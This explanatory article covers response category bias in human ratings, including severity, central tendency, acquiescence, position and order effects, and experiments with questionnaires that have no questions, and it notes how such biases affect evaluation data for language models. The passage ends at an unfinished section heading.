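# Response category bias in human ratings: why judges favour some categories and what this does to evaluation data

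## What is response category bias?

Response category bias is the tendency of people rating or labelling items to choose some answers more or less often than the items warrant. A teacher who almost never gives full marks may have it, and so may a survey respondent who agrees with nearly every statement. Psychologists first studied it in laboratory judgements, questionnaires and true-false exams. It now also matters in artificial intelligence, because many datasets use human ratings as labels and developers train and evaluate language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

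A judge, also called a "rater" or "annotator", is a person who assigns an answer to an item. The categories are the answers a judge may give, such as the points of a five-point scale, "yes" and "no", "hateful" and "not hateful", or "first answer is better" and "second answer is better". Language models also assign answers, and a model used this way is an automated judge.

### Items, thresholds and categories

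In a rating task, a judge assigns an item, such as a chatbot's answer, a student essay or a social media comment, to one of a set of categories. Nobody can directly observe the quality being rated, such as helpfulness or hatefulness. The judge forms an impression of how much of it the item has, then chooses a category to express that impression. *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* describes this as a mapping from a hidden opinion onto the scale.

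The simplest model of how a judge maps underlying quality to categories is a row of thresholds. Each threshold is the level of quality at which the judge moves from one category to the next, so a five-point scale has four. An item's category number is one more than the number of thresholds its quality exceeds.

Suppose four answers have quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two judges perceive those values without error. Each rating is one more than the number of the judge's thresholds that the answer exceeds. Judge A has thresholds at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so A rates the answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge B has thresholds at −1, 0, 3.5 and 6. All four answers exceed −1 and 0, only the best exceeds 3.5, and none exceeds 6, so B rates them 3, 3, 3 and 4.

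Both judges saw the same thing, yet they gave the same rating to only one of the four answers. Their averages are close (3.5 and 3.25), so comparing averages would miss most of the difference. B rated the three weakest answers 3, so their order cannot be recovered from B's ratings. Someone with only B's data could not tell whether B found those answers equally good or found them different but has a very wide category 3.

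Treating A's evenly spaced thresholds as unbiased is a convention. *Constrained Dual Scaling* makes a convention of this kind explicit. It defines a person as having no response style if the mapping is a straight line, and as having one if the mapping keeps opinions in order but bends, as B's does. By this definition, a judge who gave every answer one point less than A would have no response style, because the mapping would still be a straight line. Survey researchers often want to correct for that shift too. *Competing for the same value segments?*, a study of Dutch politics, gives the example of one person who uses categories 1 and 2 and another who uses 2 and 3. The two can have the same profile of values and differ only in their average. Such a shift affects comparisons between judges' scores, so the wider usage, which counts it as a bias, is more useful for rating data.

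Unlike A and B, a real judge may also place the same item a little higher one day and a little lower the next, so statistical models give each category a probability. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies such a model to hate-speech labels. In its model, the odds of one category against the category below it depend on the comment, the survey question, the judge and the threshold between the two categories. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually treat each judge's strictness as constant, which may be unrealistic.

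### The main forms

Severity is how low a judge's ratings are overall for items of the same quality, and leniency is its opposite. A severe judge's thresholds are all higher. Judge C in the table below has A's thresholds plus 1, and gives every answer one point less than A does. The word "severe" can mislead when the scale measures something bad. Sachdeva and Boudol call a judge of hate speech severe if the judge has a high threshold for hatefulness, so a severe judge lets more comments pass.

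Central tendency is a preference for the middle categories. Judge B has it, because the thresholds on either side of category 3 are far apart. One figure for severity may not be enough to describe a judge like B, who rates the weakest answer higher than A does but the two best answers lower. Extreme responding is a preference for the end categories. Judge D has it, because D's thresholds are so close together that each of the four answers falls below all of them or above all of them.

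| Judge | Thresholds | Ratings of answers with quality 1, 2, 3, 4 | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | evenly spaced, for comparison |
| B | −1, 0, 3.5, 6 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | central tendency |
| C | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | severity |
| D | 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | extreme responding |

Acquiescence is a preference for "yes", "true" or "agree" regardless of the content. It is easy to confuse with leniency, but reversing the question distinguishes the two. A lenient judge will say "yes" when asked whether a middling answer is helpful and "no" when asked whether it is unhelpful, while an acquiescent judge may well say "yes" both times. Some people instead disagree with whatever they read, which survey researchers call disacquiescence.

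Position preference is a tendency to choose an option because of where or when it appears. It is most obvious when a judge compares two answers side by side. Thresholds can still describe this bias if they apply to the difference in quality between the two answers. A neutral judge picks the first answer whenever its quality minus the quality of the second is above 0. A judge who leans towards the first answer might have a threshold of −0.5 instead. If this judge sees an answer of quality 2.8 followed by one of quality 3.0, the difference is −0.2, so the first answer wins. If the order is swapped, the difference is +0.2 and the answer shown first wins again. With answers of quality 2 and 3, the better one wins in either order. On this model, position preference changes the result only when the answers are close in quality. If the judge can also say "slightly better" or "much better", there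 are more thresholds on the same scale of differences.

All of this assumes that the categories have an order, or at least that judges compare two options on one quality. Many labelling tasks meet neither condition. If judges sort customers' messages into "billing", "technical" and "other", the categories don't lie along a scale, so there is no threshold to shift. A judge can still favour a category, for example by filing a fifth of the true billing messages and a fifth of the true technical messages under "other" while hardly ever making the opposite mistake. The natural way to describe this judge is with a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the judge reports each category for each true category. It requires many more numbers than a row of thresholds, and some way of knowing the true categories.

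### Neighbouring effects

Ratings also differ between judges for many other reasons, of which random error is the most familiar. Judge A may perceive the answer of quality 2 as 2.6 one day and give it a 4, then perceive it as 1.4 another day and give it a 2. Over many repetitions, A's ratings would average out near 3, but judge C, whose threshold for a 3 is at 2.5, would still average about 2. Similarly, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint on automated judges of student essays, found that repeated scoring made a judge's score stable, but averaging the repeats did not make it more accurate. A respondent who ignores the questions and picks answers at random need not favour any category, although *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* lists random answering among nine response styles.

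Judges may also disagree about the items themselves. One judge may find a blunt answer more helpful than a gentle one, while another finds the reverse. If both perceive the same qualities, different fixed thresholds cannot explain this, because thresholds can merge items into one category but cannot reverse their order. A clear reversal that persists when the ratings are repeated is therefore evidence of real disagreement. Sachdeva and Boudol note that people can reasonably disagree on subjective tasks.

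Two judges who put items in the same order but draw the lines between categories in different places may be doing so out of habit, or they may hold different considered views about what deserves the word "helpful". The psychologist Samuel Messick, in his encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, describes two people with identical interests who fill in a form with the options "like", "indifferent" and "dislike". One uses "like" for everything he does not dislike, while the other uses it only for things he actively desires, so their scores come out quite different. Messick classes this as bias, but it could equally be a fault in the form, which did not define "like". How far a stricter threshold counts as bias depends on whether the task defines its categories, and many rating tasks do not.

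The halo effect can occur only when a judge rates the same item on several criteria. A judge who scores an essay for grammar and argument separately shows halo when a good overall impression raises both scores, so that they agree more closely than the essay justifies. A lenient judge gives all the essays high marks on both, whereas a judge with halo gives high marks to the essays that made a good impression.

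A judge may also favour some feature of the content, such as length or a confident tone, that is not the quality the task is about. This can be called content bias. In the threshold picture, content bias changes where an item seems to lie, while category bias changes where the thresholds lie. If judge A perceives long answers as one unit better than they are, and only the answer of quality 2 is long, then that answer rises from a 3 to a 4 and the other three keep their ratings. Swapping the order of two answers helps distinguish content bias from position preference, because a judge who favours length will still choose the long answer after the swap, while one who favours the first position will choose whichever answer now comes first. Content bias cannot be distinguished from category bias when the items do not vary in the favoured feature. For example, if every answer in a batch is long,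 a preference for length looks exactly like leniency.

Messick's entry includes a borderline case, the tendency to endorse statements that describe desirable traits. People who do this are reacting to what the statement says, if only in a general way. Messick still counts it as a response set, because the effect shrinks when people must choose between two equally desirable statements. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, a paper on high-stakes personality tests, reserves the term "response style" for preferences among categories regardless of what the items say. This narrower definition suits rating data better, because adjusting thresholds will do nothing about a preference for long answers.

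### From "halo" to response styles

The oldest version of the problem concerned the middle category. Experimenters in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, asked people whether one weight was heavier than another, lighter, or equal. *Middle Category ("?") Response* (Rosenberg, Izard and Hollander, 1953), a report for the US Navy, traces the argument over whether to allow "equal" back to the psychologist Edward Titchener, who did not settle it. Angell observed in 1907 that people differed in how often they said "equal", and he attributed this to deliberate and impulsive temperaments. Fernberger later found that the instructions also affected the number of "equal" answers.

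In 1937, Irving Lorge extended the question to questionnaires by comparing the same people's answers on four of them, which measured personality, vocational interests and attitudes. He found that people who often used a category on one tended to use the corresponding category on the others. For instance, those who often answered "?" on the personality inventory also tended to do so on an attitude scale. Lorge concluded that the method of rating introduced an effect of its own, which he called "halo", a word that now means something else. He also concluded that a leaning towards "yes", "no" or "?" might be a symptom of personality. Rosenberg and colleagues note that Lorge's correlations went unreported, but they give some of their own. Among 344 naval aviation cadets, the number of "?" answers on one personality inventory correlated at .70 to .76 with the number on two others from the same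 series.

Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, showed in 1942 how such a habit could affect an exam. He compared students' scores on two true-false tests with their course grades, which came from other kinds of test. Scores on the false statements correlated with the grades at .67 and .70, while scores on the true statements correlated at only .22 and .32. Acquiescence would explain the gap. Students who lean towards "true" when they don't know the answer get the true statements right anyway, so those statements do little to distinguish them from students who know the material.

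In 1946 Cronbach gave the name "response set" to any tendency that leads a person consistently to answer differently from how they would if the same content came in another form. His list included acquiescence, readiness to guess when unsure, differences in how people understand the categories, and a preference for speed over accuracy. The term is broader than response category bias, since working fast is not a preference for any category. He thought response sets generally limited what a test could validly measure, and in 1950 he advised test makers to avoid them unless the set was itself what they wanted to measure.

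Cronbach had already acknowledged that some response sets last for a single sitting and others for years. In 1958 Douglas Jackson and Messick proposed the term "response style" for lasting sets that reflect personality, which left "set" for passing reactions to a particular test. Some later researchers treat the two terms as synonyms, and others use "set" for biases that depend on the items' content. The distinction is useful because the remedy for a passing reaction is a better form, while a judge will carry a lasting habit to the next task.

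Cronbach also claimed that response sets matter most when the task is unclear or the person does not know the answer. Messick (1987), in *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles*, described this as a matter of degree, with response sets having more influence the less people can answer from the content. This is compatible with the threshold picture. A judge who cannot place an item firmly on the scale, and knows only that it lies somewhere in a wide range, must choose a category by some other means. A vague rubric, an unfamiliar subject or two answers of nearly equal quality would all put a judge in that position. Psychologists have also tested the extreme case, a questionnaire with no questions.

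## Which answers do people choose when there is no question?

In 1954, the psychologists Berg and Rapaport gave people a form that listed answer options, such as "yes" and "no", with no question attached. People favoured the positive options. If they had no preference among the categories themselves, they would have chosen each option about equally often, since there was no question to give them a reason to prefer one. Their choices also depended on their sex and on the position of the options.

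In *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions*, Van Heerden and Hoogstraten (1979) repeated the experiment with 197 first-year psychology students in the Netherlands. The students again preferred "yes", "true" and "satisfied" to "no", "false" and "dissatisfied". This time, neither sex nor position made a difference.

### Ten empty items

*Answers without questions* (van IJzendoorn, 1984) gives the counts for every option. The subjects were 175 first-year education students at Leiden University, who took part during a methodology course. They first rated 25 statements about women's social roles, then answered ten numbered items that had answer options but no questions. Van IJzendoorn told the students that he wanted to check "how well you can guess answers to questions which are unknown to you". He asked them to suppose that every option could fit the missing question, and to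 pick the one they thought was right.

| Item | Share of students choosing each option | Differs from equal shares? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes 57%, not sure 27%, no 16% | yes |
| 2 | "1" 8%, "2" 30%, "3" 43%, "4" 19% | yes |
| 3 | very satisfied 23%, satisfied 57%, unsatisfied 12%, very unsatisfied 8% | yes |
| 4 | first 35%, second 36%, third 29% | no |
| 5 | true 56%, false 44% | no |
| 6 | A 24%, B 28%, C 35%, D 13% | yes |
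| 7 | always 23%, sometimes 64%, never 12% | yes |
| 8 | agree 49%, indifferent 16%, disagree 35% | yes |
| 9 | 0–1.5 cm 8%, 1.5–3.5 cm 13%, 3.5–6.5 cm 37%, 6.5–8.5 cm 25%, 8.5–10 cm 17% | yes |
| 10 | very certain 47%, neutral 44%, very uncertain 9% | yes |

The last column depends on Pearson's chi-square test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from the counts one would expect. On the first item, 97 students chose "yes", 46 "not sure" and 27 "no". Equal shares would have put about 56.7 students in each category. The test squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

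(97 − 56.7)²/56.7 + (46 − 56.7)²/56.7 + (27 − 56.7)²/56.7 ≈ 28.6 + 2.0 + 15.6 ≈ 46

If the three options were equally attractive, a total above 6 would occur only about one time in twenty, and a total of 46 would practically never occur. Nearly all of the 46 comes from the surplus of "yes" answers and the shortage of "no" answers.

Two items did not differ significantly from chance. The students split almost evenly between "first", "second" and "third". On the true-false item, 96 chose "true" and 74 chose "false", which gives a chi-square of 2.8, below the 3.8 needed for significance. A split of 98 to 72 would have been significant. This is weak evidence that the students had no preference for "true", since the result was so close to significance and they leaned the same way as those in 1979.

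Van IJzendoorn sees two tendencies in these results. Students avoided negative options, as on the items about satisfaction and certainty, and they avoided extreme ones, as on the items with numbers and frequencies. The two tendencies can conflict. "Very certain" is both positive and extreme, and 47% chose it. "Indifferent" lies in the middle, yet it was the least popular option on its item. Van IJzendoorn suggests that the word sounded more negative to the students than "disagree" did, and that they felt obliged to have an opinion. That may be right, but without a rule for which tendency is stronger, the account can fit many patterns after the fact. The letters show the avoidance of extremes more clearly because none of them is positive or negative. B and C together received 62% of the answers, compared with the 50% that equal shares would give.

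The item with lengths is harder to interpret because its intervals are not equally wide. The middle one covers 3 cm and the two at the ends cover 1.5 cm each. Van IJzendoorn thinks that students chose the widest interval because it was the safest guess, which is sensible if the hidden answer could be any length up to 10 cm. But width cannot explain why 30 students chose the top interval and only 13 the bottom one. Students also favoured larger quantities in the item with plain numbers, where 105 chose "3" or "4" and 65 chose "1" or "2". Neither avoiding negative options nor avoiding extremes explains this preference.

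Safe guessing may also explain some of the other favourites. Van IJzendoorn had asked the students to guess the right answer to a real but hidden question. Few things happen always or never, so "sometimes" is a safe guess for almost any question. Likewise, a student who believes that most people report being satisfied has good reason to guess "satisfied". If so, the percentages reflect what students know about questionnaires as well as which words they like. The effect on ratings could still be the same, because a judge who falls back on the category that is usually right will use it too often for difficult items.

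### Position, sex and the wording of the task

The conflict between the 1954 and 1979 results matters because the effect of an option's position is easy to confuse with the effect of its meaning. In van IJzendoorn's table, "yes", "true", "agree" and "very certain" all come first on their items. If the form used the same order, position could explain some of their popularity.

His results make it unlikely that position in the list was the main cause. The first option won on only four of the ten items, the four just mentioned. "Very satisfied", "always", "A" and "1" were also listed first, and all of them lost clearly to a later option. The figures for "yes" and "agree" could still include a small advantage from being listed first. To measure it, a researcher would have to print the options in reverse order for half the students and compare the two groups. Only 17% of van IJzendoorn's students,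 or about 30 people, were men, which is too few to detect any but a large difference between the sexes, and he reports no comparison. The disagreement between 1954 and 1979 therefore remains unresolved. The two groups of subjects came from different countries and generations, and either could explain it.

The preference for positive options has held up better, but instructions can alter it. In *Response preference as a function of instructions in an unstructured questionnaire* (1980), Van Heerden and Hoogstraten gave 235 college students ten empty items with one of four instructions. The students again preferred positive options to negative or neutral ones. On three items, the instruction affected the strength of this preference, making the answers more evenly spread without changing the options' order of popularity. On one item, the order reversed when the instruction mentioned a different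 type of response. Van IJzendoorn's later summary of the experiment, that instructions had no influence, is too strong. Dessens and Jansen reanalysed the same data in *Vragenlijsten met en zonder vragen* ("Questionnaires with and without questions") and concluded that the clarity of the instructions mattered, along with the type and order of the items and how similar the respondents were.

Mood also seems to affect which answers people choose, so a preference for "yes" is unlikely to be a fixed property of the word. *The differential effect of induced response sets in a questionnaire without questions* (1986) reports an experiment with 140 Dutch psychology students, some of whom answered in an induced state of frustration. Frustration led to more negative answers in general, as it had in an earlier experiment by Dubey and Verma in India. Two other induced states produced much the same answers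 as the standard instructions, possibly because of a ceiling effect, in which answers are already so far in one direction that they can move little further.

### Why almost everyone answered

Van IJzendoorn had expected many students to refuse, because he thought an impossible task would frustrate them. Only five of the 175 did, and the other 97% answered questions that did not exist. Eight of the ten items have 170 answers and the other two have 171, so the five must have left nearly every item blank. He contrasts them with the ten students who had missing answers on the real attitude scale. The comparison is not quite fair, because a student could have missed one of that scale's 25 statements by accident, while the five were plainly refusing.

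Van IJzendoorn's explanation is that the students went along because they trusted the researcher. During the session they wondered aloud where the questions were, but they suspected that the study had some hidden purpose. He compares this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed a scientist's orders to give what they believed were electric shocks. A simpler reason may be that the students had been told to guess, and guessing was a reasonable response. He did not ask them afterwards why they went along, so his results don't show whether they did so out of obedience, curiosity or a willingness to play a guessing game.

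People will also answer questions about things that do not exist. Psych Web's *Other Problems with Polls*, a teaching page, describes a survey in which George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati asked people about repealing the "1975 public affairs act", which Congress had never passed. About a third of the respondents took a side. When Bishop let them say that they had "no opinion", at most 10% did. Most of these opinions therefore depended on the lack of a "no opinion" option. Van IJzendoorn's students had no such option on most of the items. Even "not sure" was, under his instructions, one of the possible right answers to the hidden question, so a student who chose it was guessing like any other.

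According to the same page, a magazine publisher showed people some articles and asked whether they had read them. About 20% claimed to have read at least one, although none had yet appeared in print. These people may have been inclined to answer "yes", but they may also have honestly mistaken the articles for similar ones they had read elsewhere.

Unlike an empty item, a question about a fictitious law contains words that people can respond to. Someone who thinks there are too many federal laws can sensibly favour repealing one they have never heard of. That answer expresses a real opinion, and a pollster could learn something about the person's politics from it. Bishop's results therefore show that people will answer without knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that people do so because they like a particular category.

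### What people put in place of the question

The same doubt applies to questionnaires with little or no content. In 2017 Andrew Maul published three experiments with meaningless items, which *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes and extends. In one experiment, each item consisted only of a number. Maul calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people's answers to different items go together, with a usual maximum of 1. The blank items reached 0.96, meaning that people who gave a high answer to one tended to give high answers to the rest.

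Maul's figure shows that individuals answered consistently from one blank item to the next, which looks much more like a personal response style than van IJzendoorn's finding does. Van IJzendoorn showed that some options are more popular than others in a group, which could happen even if no individual had a consistent preference.

However, high consistency within one sitting is poor evidence of a lasting habit. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017) point out in *How to Measure Nothing* that people might answer the first item at random and then repeat that answer to be consistent. If everyone rolled a die for the first item and gave the same answer to all the others, alpha would be exactly 1, even though nobody preferred any category and a second session would produce new answers.

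People do not always repeat their answers, though. *The Imaginary Questionnaire*, a report on another form without questions, found that respondents gave nearly uniform answers less often than chance would predict. They also avoided long runs of one answer and strict alternation between two. The proposed explanation is that people reject any sequence that seems to have a pattern or a simple cause, because it does not look random to them. Maul's results may differ because respondents understood the task differently. People who are guessing vary their answers to make them look like guesses, but Maul asked for opinions and gut feelings, which people have reason to keep consistent. In both cases the answer to one item depends on the answers before it, so an option's popularity on a single empty item may be partly due to what respondents chose just before.

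Maul replaced "intelligence" with the invented word "gavagai" in a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence. Rhemtulla and colleagues also suggest that people might supply their own meaning for the word. If one respondent takes it to mean personality and another talent, each can answer every item sincerely.

Arias et al. tested the idea by giving the "gavagai" items to 610 people and then asking whether they had assigned the word a meaning, which 81.3% had. Alpha was 0.97 both among those who read it as "intelligence" and among those who read it as "personality", but only 0.55 among those who gave it no meaning. Much of the consistency in the whole sample therefore came from people who were answering a question they had supplied themselves. Participants described their interpretations after they had finished the items, so some may have made one up when asked, but that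 would not easily explain such a large difference in the answers they had already given.

Their second experiment removed most of these clues. In it, 548 people rated how accurately invented adjectives such as "cethonit" and "wirington" described them, on a five-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". A statistical model sorted the respondents into three groups. About 41% kept close to "very inaccurate", 8% kept close to the midpoint, and the remaining 51% spread their answers more widely but unevenly. In this last group, 44% of answers fell in the second-lowest category and under 2% in "very accurate", whereas random answering would put about 20% in each.

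No group of yes-sayers appeared, which is the reverse of what the Dutch studies found. The task probably explains the difference. Guessing "yes" to a hidden question commits a student to nothing, but calling "wirington" a very accurate description of oneself is an odd claim, and someone who does not know the word can reasonably deny that it fits. Answers to empty items were uneven in all the experiments. Which category people favour depends on what the categories seem to mean in the task, so raters of a new kind of item may not lean towards "yes" as Dutch students did in 1979.

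### Do the preferences carry over to real questions?

Answers to empty items matter to people who use ratings only if the same preferences affect judgements of items that have content. Van IJzendoorn's students had also completed the attitude scale, and he found no relationship between their scores on it and their answers to the ten empty items. He concluded that response styles depend at least partly on the situation, not only on the person, and that they have little influence when questions are clear. This agrees with Cronbach's claim that response sets matter most when a task is unclear.

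The null result counts against the view that a liking for "yes" largely determines people's scores on an ordinary attitude scale with statements worded in one direction. If it did, the students who chose "yes" when there was no question should have stood out. But van IJzendoorn's scale was poorly suited to detecting a weaker effect, because its statements pointed in both directions. One was that a woman's career matters less than a man's, and another was that women are as good as men at complicated technical matters. Agreeing with the first lowers a person's score for egalitarian attitudes and agreeing with the second raises it, so the effect of a general tendency to agree tends to cancel out.

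Suppose that 13 of the 25 statements were egalitarian and 12 were not, and that a student's tendency to agree moved every answer half a point towards "agree". The 13 egalitarian statements would add 6.5 points to the score and the other 12 would subtract 6, for a net change of half a point. If all 25 statements were worded in the same direction, the score would change by 12.5 points. Van IJzendoorn does not give the actual mix, but the closer it was to even, the less one could learn about acquiescence from a score on the scale.

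A single empty item is also a very rough measure of a person's style. Random variation in two measures weakens the correlation between them, approximately by this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random. The attitude scale had a reliability of about 0.87, judging by its alpha. If one empty item had a reliability of 0.10 as a measure of yes-saying, and yes-saying truly correlated at 0.30 with the attitude score, the observed correlation would be about 0.09. With 165 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so van IJzendoorn would probably have missed a true correlation of 0.30. He does not give the size of the correlations he found, so readers cannot judge how large an effect his data could rule out.

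He also did not vary how clear the real questions were. His students had probably thought about women's careers before, and a null result on a familiar subject cannot show what happens when a question is merely vague. A better test would give the same people a series of items ranging from clear to empty and count how often each person chose each category at each level of clarity. If van IJzendoorn is right, personal preferences should show up more strongly as the items lose content.

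## Why do people favour some categories, and is it a lasting habit?

Most items that judges rate have content, and with enough effort a judge could usually choose a fitting category for them. One influential explanation for why people still favour certain categories is that answering carefully is hard work and a rough answer is often good enough.

### Saving effort

In *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2009) divide careful answering into four steps. A respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgement and matches the judgement to a category. Krosnick had argued in 1991 that many people cut these steps short. He called this satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling for a satisfactory option instead of seeking the best. In its weak form, people go through all four steps carelessly and take the first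 answer that seems acceptable. In its strong form, they skip the search and the judgement and pick whatever will look reasonable.

If this is right, people should satisfice more when the task is hard, when they are less able to do it, or when they don't care about it. Acquiescence fits this fairly well, since people acquiesce more when questions are difficult, when they are tired from earlier questions, and when they have less education. Someone who agrees with a statement should disagree with its opposite, but across ten studies an average of 52% agreed with a statement and only 42% disagreed with its opposite. From this and similar comparisons, Krosnick and Presser estimate the effect at about 10%.

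Politeness, or deference to an interviewer of higher status, could explain some of these results, but it does not explain why tired people agree more. A direct test would be to make the questions easier, or the respondents more motivated, and see whether acquiescence falls. Krosnick and Presser knew of no evidence on whether it does.

People can also choose "don't know" as a shortcut, even when they have an opinion. When Gilljam and Granberg asked people about building nuclear power plants, 15% chose "don't know" when it was offered. On two later questions without that option, only 3% and 4% gave no opinion. The later answers also predicted how people voted in a referendum on nuclear power some months afterwards, so most of them were probably real opinions. George Bishop's question about a fictitious law showed that a "no opinion" option can remove invented opinions, but it can evidently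 remove real ones too.

The least tiring answer is sometimes "no". Many surveys use filter questions, such as whether someone bought a coat last month, and ask about the price and the shop only if the answer is "yes". Researchers can put these follow-ups straight after each filter question or save them until the respondent has answered all the filters. People say "yes" more often when the follow-ups are saved until the end. When follow-ups come straight after each filter, respondents may learn that "yes" brings more questions, but saving them until the end may also encourage acquiescence.

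To distinguish between the two explanations, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, linked answers from a telephone survey to administrative records. They found strong support for the first explanation and less for the second. But the effect did not always appear, and an earlier experiment that could check some of the answers had found no gain in accuracy from saving the follow-ups until the end. People who label data face similar incentives if one label requires a written explanation and another does not, so Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues, in *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, applied the same design to labelling tweets and photographs of damaged buildings.

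### The order of the options

A judge who takes the first acceptable option will favour options near the top of a list. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, tested this in the General Social Survey, a large American interview survey. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. The analysis covered 905 people who saw the standard order and 446 who saw the reverse.

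| Quality | Place in standard order | Chose it | Place in reversed order | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgement | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Is responsible | 10 | 34.1% | 4 | 33.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

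Good manners fell from the fifth most popular quality to the eleventh. Honesty came first in both groups, but its lead over sound judgement shrank from 27 percentage points to under 8. Responsibility moved up six places in the list and gained nothing, so the effect was not a fixed gain for each place. Order made almost no difference when the interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that this was because people knew the list by then and had three fewer qualities to consider.

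The experiment did not assign people to the two orders purely at random, and those who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this flaw probably hid part of the effect. Education would not easily explain why qualities tended to gain whenever they were near the top. But the experiment cannot show which order more accurately reflects people's values. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that this limit generally applies to experiments comparing two forms of an opinion question.

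When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the last one usually has the advantage. Each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the one before, and the last is freshest in memory when the listener answers. Psychologists call an advantage for early options primacy and an advantage for late ones recency.

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) combined 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, all on questions with two options. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when interviewers read it last instead of first. This recency effect was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, and the opposite, a primacy effect, was significant in 1.8%. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, which is enough to account for the primacy effects.

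Small samples may explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. The average experiment had 853 people, and about half heard each order. With groups of that size, a difference has to reach nearly 7 points to be significant, so a single survey would usually miss a 2-point effect.

The recency effect was larger when the question was hard to understand, when the options were full sentences and when many questions had come before. It was also larger for questions beginning "Which of the following", because people know to wait for the options. With a question such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?", they can start thinking at the first question mark. Knäuper (2007) adds that older people show larger order effects, especially by telephone, as one would expect if limited working memory is partly responsible.

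Rating scales work differently because a judge can form an opinion before looking at the categories. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, in *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging*, suggest that each person has a range of acceptable answers and that a satisficing judge takes the first category inside it. Judges would then favour the start of the scale whether they read it or hear it, and the left side if it is printed from left to right.

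This left-side preference exists in some data, but it is much smaller than researchers once thought. In an early review, MeasuringU, a user-research company, estimated it at about 7.5% of the scale's range. In a 2019 experiment, 546 IBM employees rated a piece of software on scales running in one direction or the other, and the difference was 1% of the range (95% confidence interval −3.9% to 5.8%). MeasuringU went back to the original studies after this experiment.

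Some of the older evidence for a left-side preference did not separate it from the effect of answering twice. In 1991 Chan gave 102 students in Taipei a form with the positive answers on the left and, five weeks later, a form with them on the right. Scores were higher on the first form, but every student took the forms in the same order. Weng and Cheng repeated the study in 2000 with 858 students and varied the order. Scores tended to fall the second time even among students who got the same form twice. Scores fell by 1.6% of the range when the positive answers moved from left to right, and by 4.1% when they moved from right to left. A left-side preference would have made the first of these falls the larger one.

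MeasuringU found four credible estimates. Three favoured the left (1%, 2% and 1.8%) and Weng and Cheng's favoured the right (2.5%), so the average was 0.6% for the left. The 2.5% looks too large. It is the gap between the two falls, and the effect of the form counts twice in that gap because it makes one fall smaller and the other larger. Halving the 2.5% to 1.25% raises the average to about 0.9%, which is still less than 0.04 of a point on a five-point scale.

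The contrast with the list of 13 qualities probably comes from the number of acceptable answers. Most of those qualities could reasonably be in a parent's top three. A judge with a definite view of one item will accept perhaps two neighbouring categories, so the order has much less influence on the choice.

### Weak evidence and the pull to the middle

Satisficing makes category preferences look like carelessness, but a careful judge has reasons for them as well. Suppose a judge wants each rating to be as close as possible to the item's true quality, so that the average squared error is as small as it can be. The judge knows roughly how good such items usually are and has an impression of this one, which contains some random error. If quality and error both follow bell-shaped distributions, the best estimate is a weighted average:

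best estimate = w × impression + (1 − w) × usual quality

w = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the judge's errors)

The weight w is close to 1 when the judge sees the items clearly and close to 0 when the judge is nearly guessing. Suppose the usual quality is 3 on a five-point scale, the variance of true quality is 1, and an answer seems like a 5 to the judge.

| Variance of the judge's errors | w | Best estimate | Nearest category |
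|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3 |

The same impression can therefore justify three different ratings. The third judge makes fewer large errors than if they recorded every impression unchanged. The drawback is that the ratings vary less than the items do, which makes good and bad items harder to tell apart. Someone who looked only at the ratings would think this judge had a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

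The formula pulls ratings towards the usual quality, which may not be the middle of the scale. If most answers deserve a 4, an uncertain judge should drift towards 4. This can help distinguish uncertainty from a simple preference for the middle category, although a judge's idea of usual quality also depends on the other items in the set.

Research on the middle category gives this explanation only mixed support. If people chose the middle because they could not answer, less educated and less knowledgeable people should choose it more often. Krosnick and Presser report several studies in which education made no difference, and one in which knowledge of the subject made none. In some studies, however, people with less interest in a topic chose the middle more often. When O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues removed the middle category in 1999, people chose more or less at random between the categories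 on either side, and the ratings became less reliable. Many of them presumably had a middling opinion that neither category matched. But these questions were about people's own attitudes, for which "neutral" can be an accurate answer, so they are a weak test of how judges estimate the quality of something else.

### What an error costs

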